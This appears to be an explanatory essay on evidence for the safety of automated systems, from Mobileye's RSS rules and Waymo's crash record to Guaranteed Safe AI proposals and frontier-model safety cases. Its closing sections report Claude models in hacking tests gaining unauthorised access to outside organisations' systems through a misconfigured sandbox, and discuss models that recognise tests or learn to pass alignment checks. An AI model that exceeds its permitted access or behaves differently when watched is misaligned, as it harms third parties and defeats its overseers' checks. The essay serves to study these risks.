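Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 45 mph, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates to 21.5 m/s and covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the gap must be about 48 metres.

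When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at *b* or more after its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. The gap is safe when the rear car starts to drive, and it must become unsafe before any collision can happen. When it becomes unsafe, it equals *d*, which is just enough for the required braking to prevent a collision. Either the gap then becomes safe again or the rear car stops, and the argument repeats.

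*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The paper also translated the proved model into Python through steps that preserve the proof, which narrows the implementation gap. The proof covers only movement along the lane.

### Blame and the no-collision theorem

RSS treats movement across lanes similarly. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both along the road and across it, and the required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. A car that closes in from behind must brake, while cars that drift together side by side must stop moving sideways. Each car calculates its limits separately for every other car and obeys the strictest. The main theorem states that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond this way, there are no collisions.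 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects.

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. No theorem can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. Under its rules, a driver who cuts in without leaving a safe gap is to blame for the resulting crash, but the other car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another collision.

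This creates a specification gap, because people want to avoid injuries as well as blame. In one of Mobileye's examples, a pedestrian waits to cross at a red light while a car approaches on green. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that the car may drive at normal speed and is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. Many careful drivers would slow down anyway. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

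### Who sets the numbers

The theorem holds only if the assumed braking rates are right. Suppose the rear car keeps the 43-metre gap calculated for *B* = 8, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s, or 14 mph. An error in the rear car's assumed braking rate is more serious. If a wet road reduces *b* from 4 to 3 m/s², the rear car hits the front car at 10.7 m/s, even though the front car brakes no harder than assumed.

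Engineers could avoid the first error by treating every car ahead as if it could stop instantly, but the gap would then grow to 68 metres and other drivers would keep pulling into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that grew partly out of this work, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must consider but does not set their values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, cites attempts to calibrate them from recordings of human driving.

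The formula also needs accurate positions and speeds. If the sensors overstate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated gap is 2.6 metres too short, and if they miss the car altogether, the rule never applies. Mobileye uses redundancy to address such errors. It aims for at most one death per billion hours of driving and claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing.

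The arithmetic is plausible if the two sensing systems fail independently. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a failure support a rate of at most 3 in 100,000 per hour for each system, which makes the chance that both fail in the same hour about 1 in a billion. But heavy rain or low sun can affect a camera and a laser scanner together. If even 1% of one system's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the combined rate is about 300 times the target. The claim therefore depends on independence as much as on the theorem about braking, and independence is much harder to establish.

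### How many miles a death rate needs

The statistical approach is to drive and count crashes. In 2013 the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock published this figure in *Driving to Safety* in 2016, when no developer had logged much more than a million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. More demanding comparisons can take hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before public release.

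Mobileye used the same kind of calculation to argue for a formal model. Confirming that a system meets the company's target of one death per billion hours of driving would require around 30 billion miles of testing, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added that engineers would have to repeat the testing after changing a single line of the planning software.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published. The intervals are approximate and exclude uncertainty in the human benchmark.

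| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Sampling error can't explain reductions of this size. The reductions are smaller for some types of crash. Rear-end crashes that caused injuries fell by 48%, from 169 to 88, partly because a robotaxi can't stop other drivers from hitting it from behind.

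The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read descriptions of incidents from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's measured crash rate.

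Insurance claims are a third measure, and because they depend on liability, they come closer to what RSS is meant to guarantee. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

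These data show conclusively that Waymo has had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the streets it has used. A large reduction in serious injuries is also very likely. When counting serious injuries, though, Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time, and a few such cases could noticeably change a count of three.

Whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers is still unsettled. Waymo is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected over Waymo's total distance, and at half that rate, about three. A fleet no safer than human drivers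 would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so Waymo's mileage is too small to reliably show even a halving.

### The human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers the comparison uses. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police. This gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is 1.27 for a wider urban area. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the allowance for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the two benchmarks, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high without it.

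Most of that factor probably comes from comparing dense city streets with a whole urban region. Waymo's weighting is reasonable if its cars drive in the riskiest areas, and the company publishes the data needed to check. Its San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be 47% below the lower benchmark, even without adjusting that benchmark for unreported crashes, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of the benefit more than whether there is one.

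The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

Philip Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that safety involves more than a net failure rate. He also asks whether the technology shifts risk onto other people and whether the cars drive negligently, since an average can hide both problems. In the IIHS study, Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, and the interval for its rate ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's later data, which cover more miles, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. This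 largely resolves the concern about shifted risk, but only for cyclists as a group.

### Software updates and new roads

Waymo's total covers many versions of its software. A crash rate that stays low through many updates is some evidence that the company's process for testing updates works, so Mobileye's strict view that old miles don't count for new code goes too far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the 82% over 271.3 million. However, this evidence concerns the company's engineering in general and can't rule out a new fault in the latest version.

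A fault of that kind appeared in 2025. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo stated that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release.

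Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the recalled software covered roughly 22 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate, that distance would produce about 0.24 serious-injury crashes on average. Even if the software had made such crashes ten times as common, there would have been a 9% chance of seeing none. A doubling of all injury crashes, from 15 to 30, would have been much easier to notice. Crash counts can therefore reveal a general decline in safety within weeks but can easily miss a rare, severe fault.

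New places raise a similar problem. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. In 2026 NHTSA announced a recall because the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Another recall concerned cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it. In both cases Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a fix, which kept them closer to the conditions their crash record covers.

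### Simulation as evidence

Simulators can provide billions of miles cheaply, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's crash rate perfectly. Engineers then change the policy, and the new version very rarely makes a strange movement that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If the simulated drivers don't react as people would, the simulator will miss these crashes.

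Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, adds that nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be. In one driving study he cites, a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a detailed one. But a policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on quirks of the simulator that the real world lacks, much as optimal controllers for Doyle's plant depended on an exact actuator gain.

These objections apply mainly to simulations without crashes. Simulated failures are more convincing, because engineers can examine each one and try to reproduce it. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average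 human driver. The simulator would have to overstate the crash rate roughly 1,000-fold for the system to match that driver. The result also shows that Waymo's record can't be generalized to all driverless cars.

Some of the limited evidence on deaths comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is easy to believe because replacing the driver removes speeding and drunk driving as causes. The second depends more on how accurately the simulator reproduces a crash that is already developing.

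### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash and a 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down development programmes.

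Under rules such as RSS, the human driver would probably bear most of the blame for the first impact. The dragging was a separate failure. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but nobody had specified that the car must first make sure no one was trapped underneath. RSS does forbid a stopped car to start while someone is too close in front of it, but that rule could have helped only if the car had detected where the pedestrian was. The rules also treat people as objects at a distance from the car, so they don't cover someone under the chassis.

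Crash statistics would not have revealed this failure either. They count each crash once, under its most severe injury, so if the first impact had already injured her seriously, the dragging would not have changed the total. Engineers learned of the missing requirement by investigating this one crash. Cruise's recall the following month changed what its cars did after a collision.

### Safety cases and recalls in 2025 and 2026

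Companies combine these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo tests each new version against acceptance criteria to decide whether it is ready for release, and explains in its safety case why passing those tests should be enough. It later uses the crash record to check that the process worked, but states that the record doesn't itself establish what is "safe enough". A theorem such as Mobileye's can support one step of a safety case, for example that the planner keeps a sufficient gap, but other evidence is needed for the sensors, the brakes and the behaviour of other drivers.

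Outsiders have less data. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its rivals don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which should leave researchers fewer trivial incidents to sort by hand. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying the present system still isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

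NHTSA can also act on a specific behaviour without waiting for crash rates to change. It opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, reasoning from one incident and the fleet's mileage that earlier ones were likely. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated all its cars by mid-November. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then opened its own inquiry. It lists new incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

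On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations had happened after the company said its software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The requirement to stay stopped while a bus's red lights flash is much easier to write down than safe driving in general, so engineers could test for it directly or build it into a formal rule. But a proof about the planner would help only if the car recognised the bus and its signals, and injury statistics don't include violations that injure nobody.

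## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs about general-purpose systems

A rule about stopping for school buses covers one situation and one kind of machine. General-purpose AI systems answer questions, write software and operate computers for their users, so nobody can list all the situations they will meet. Some researchers nevertheless want the most capable of these systems to run only with a proof of safety, or at least a proved limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 researchers who wrote the paper include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

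Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. Tests are also weak evidence about an AI system that can recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

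### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal surrounds an AI system with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and ideally comes from public deliberation. The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification within the world model. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it, so, as with a safety filter, the guarantee doesn't depend on how engineers built the AI system or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

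Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
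| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

On this scale, a chatbot evaluation with human judges and a fixed set of tests has no world model, a level 1 specification and a level 2 verifier. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier calculates how much of the system's behaviour a finite test has left unchecked, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. The best tools for verifying neural networks are designed to reach level 9, but usually for a single decision.

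Ordinary software verification often works at level 5, the top level for world models. For example, a proof that a program sorts every list correctly holds whatever the rest of the world is like. Verification becomes harder when the specification includes effects outside the computer. The paper's examples range from translating code between programming languages to a "climate agent" that proposes verified ways to stabilise the climate. The climate agent would need a model of the climate and the ecosystem.

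### Proof-carrying code

Two of the same researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made the more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful computers be required to run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets the computer's specification. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s. As with a verifier's proof certificate, a small program can check the proof even if a far more capable AI wrote it, because no AI can prove a false theorem.

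They extend the idea to physical devices. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, the design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof of safety before operating. AI would discover useful algorithms and convert them into ordinary code, so most of the deployed software would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a program examined a trained network and wrote Python code for the algorithm it had learned. The team could then prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

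The subtitle of *Provably Safe Systems* calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but the text makes the narrower claim that no other path guarantees control. That is close to true by definition, since a guarantee in this sense requires a proof. It leaves open whether other methods can make AI safe enough.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. But a proof shows only that an action is impossible in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In one such attack, a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change, which violates the proof's assumption that memory keeps what software stores in it.

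### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

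ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have funded none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI models to acquire the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for that strand to software tools, and later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), where she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Such agreement matters because a gatekeeper offers no protection against AI systems that other people run without one.

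The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

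Work on physical systems is still preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and chosen promising applications. ARIA describes the demonstrations as future work.

### Models of people and biology

The best-known critique is Dickson (2024), *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic description of people or living things accurate enough for a proof about the description to hold in the real world. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, a computer would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had two billion atoms and was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

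The simulation would also need a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the advances in biology that some of these proposals require to a thousand years of progress.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be conservative instead of precise. It can include every action a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then prove safety for all of them. Mobileye's safe-distance rule works this way, because it assumes only a limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

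This reply works when the range of behaviour is narrow enough that the machine can still do something useful. A car can stay 43 metres behind the next one and still reach its destination. But someone who receives an answer from a chatbot can publish it, act on it or combine it with other knowledge, so a model that allowed for everything people might do with an answer would rule out almost every useful one.

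A second reply is to choose narrower tasks. A comment published with Dickson's essay objects that simulating a human body is unnecessary if the aim is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is right, since that proof needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine. The list may omit a dangerous sequence, however, which leaves a specification gap. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a stated bound, and Dickson's objection still applies to that system.

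They also suggest accounting for errors in the world model with probabilities. Suppose a policy is provably safe for *n* steps within the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Like the per-step guarantees described earlier, this bound falls quickly, to 37% after 1,000 steps if ε = 0.001. The formula also assumes that ε remains a valid limit after any run of correct steps. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 observed steps without a model error, so the guarantee still depends on the testing that the proof was meant to replace.

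An AI system that searches for good plans makes ε harder to estimate. Its search can favour plans for which the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because a plan can succeed if the planner understands one way to reach its goal, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every way harm could occur.

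Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI make a stronger argument when they point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a written model exposes those assumptions to criticism. A regulator can dispute a braking rate in a specification more easily than one hidden in a neural network's weights. But a written model exposes only the assumptions its developers noticed, so it doesn't replace testing.

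### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but engineers can't reliably extract beliefs from a neural network. An easily measured substitute for harm may stop matching it once an AI system optimises for the substitute (Goodhart's law). Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

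One way around the problem is to define safety for the whole system instead of each component. For example, engineers can require that a car never hits anything, even though nobody can write a formal definition of a pedestrian for its camera's neural network. Another way is to prove something stricter than safety, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world, although such an AI would be hard to use for most purposes.

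The best candidates for proof are again narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. The login guarantee protects one known system from everyone else. It is much harder to prove that an AI agent never harms any system it contacts. A sequence of ordinary messages might trigger an undiscovered fault in a server elsewhere, and no specification can describe faults that nobody has found. Formal methods are therefore better suited to protecting infrastructure from AI than to proving that a general-purpose AI is harmless.

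### Matching the proof to the machine

Dalrymple and colleagues expect a proof to help companies or governments that don't trust each other, because anyone can check it. Dickson replies that checking the logic doesn't show that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. The machine could contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspection.

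Tegmark and Omohundro would address this by building up from simple verified parts, including sensors and chips that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. This would make substitution harder, but a genuine, untampered camera still gives false information if somebody holds a photograph in front of it. Ammann says one problem the programme still has to solve is how to show that a proof belongs to a particular system.

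### Bugs in verified software

Verified software can be used to test both positions, because engineers have used it for years and other researchers have tried to break it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two translations of the same valid program behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

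They also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, the partly verified compiler. They found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in its unverified front end. Two more came from CompCert's model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so neither bug silently produced a faulty program. They also found a handful of crashes, but no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified middle section, the part where all the other compilers had bugs.

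Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The table leaves out CompCert's crashes:

| Location of the bugs | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 0 | 0 |
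| Unverified code | 6 | 11 |
| Specifications and models | 2 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 2 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the middle row concerned how the verified code communicates with the operating system, files and network. The team then built a tool to test these interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Supporters of formal proof can point to the first row, where proof removed a kind of error that years of ordinary testing had left in other compilers. According to Ammann, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel also withstood sustained attempts to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter, in an American military research programme.

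The other rows support Dickson, because every bug lay at the boundary between the proof and something outside it. That boundary is small for a compiler but much larger for a spacecraft such as the Perseverance rover, Dickson's example, whose engineers used formal tools to check its landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. For an AI system that gives medical advice or manages an ecosystem, almost everything that matters to safety is outside the program.

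### Proofs written by AI

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. A month later Axiom Math announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, a result whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that its agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

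People who predicted in 2023 and 2024 that AI would soon automate proof were right. Automation should also make verified software safer, because engineers left much of the surrounding code unverified to avoid the labour of proving it correct. Of the 24 bugs in the table, 17 were in unverified code. CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler partly in response to the bug reports, and AI could extend verification to far more code. It could also produce a new proof after every software update, which would weaken the objection that a proof covers only one version.

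Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help when the statement being proved is wrong. A reader who wants to rely on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only to understand that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and to trust a small proof checker. No measurement could make the theorem false. A theorem about an electricity grid, however, depends on the actual strength of the cables and the behaviour of the customers, which a proof checker cannot confirm.

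An AI can also satisfy a poor specification without doing what people want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and this is easy to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Part of ARIA's programme is meant to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Dickson had conceded that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would transform modelling and specification. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether it will, because mathematicians had already stated those theorems exactly.

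### A false assumption of isolation

Even a proof that an AI system can't reach the internet depends on assumptions about the equipment. The property seems ideal for formal methods because it is narrow, concerns computers, and doesn't require a definition of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude models were supposed to be isolated. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and in four cases they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

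Anthropic's search for these incidents initially relied on another false assumption, about which transcripts involved internet access. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator, the company discovered a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

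A correct proof about the isolation software would not have prevented these incidents if it took the network configuration as given. Engineers could include the configuration in the proof, but they would also need to check that the machines still match it. A simple test that tries to reach an outside address would do this, and would have caught the error before the first evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same general approach, in which monitors look for signs that the world model is wrong and a trustworthy backup takes over if they find any.

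### Safety cases for AI models

Companies currently defend the safety of their most capable models with written arguments instead of proofs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any developer continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged that matching that rigour is hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

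By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers can check these claims about computers by measurement, and perhaps prove some of them.

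The claims about a model's aims are much harder to establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about *misalignment*, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, into eight main claims. Anthropic judges, for example, that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Its evidence includes experience with earlier models and experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong. Another claim is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. A Guaranteed Safe AI proof similarly assumes that its world model contains everything relevant to safety, and both the claim and the assumption have to rest on judgement.

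Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

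The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it tested the argument more than the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

A safety argument that depends on models' limited abilities weakens as models improve. In November, after a separate assessment with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

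In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can verify such arguments yet. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may simply have learned to do well on them. Formal verification can't fill this gap because nobody has formally stated the property to be proved. It could support other parts of a safety case, such as the claim that a model can't leave its test environment, if someone also checks the cables and settings that the proof assumes are correct.
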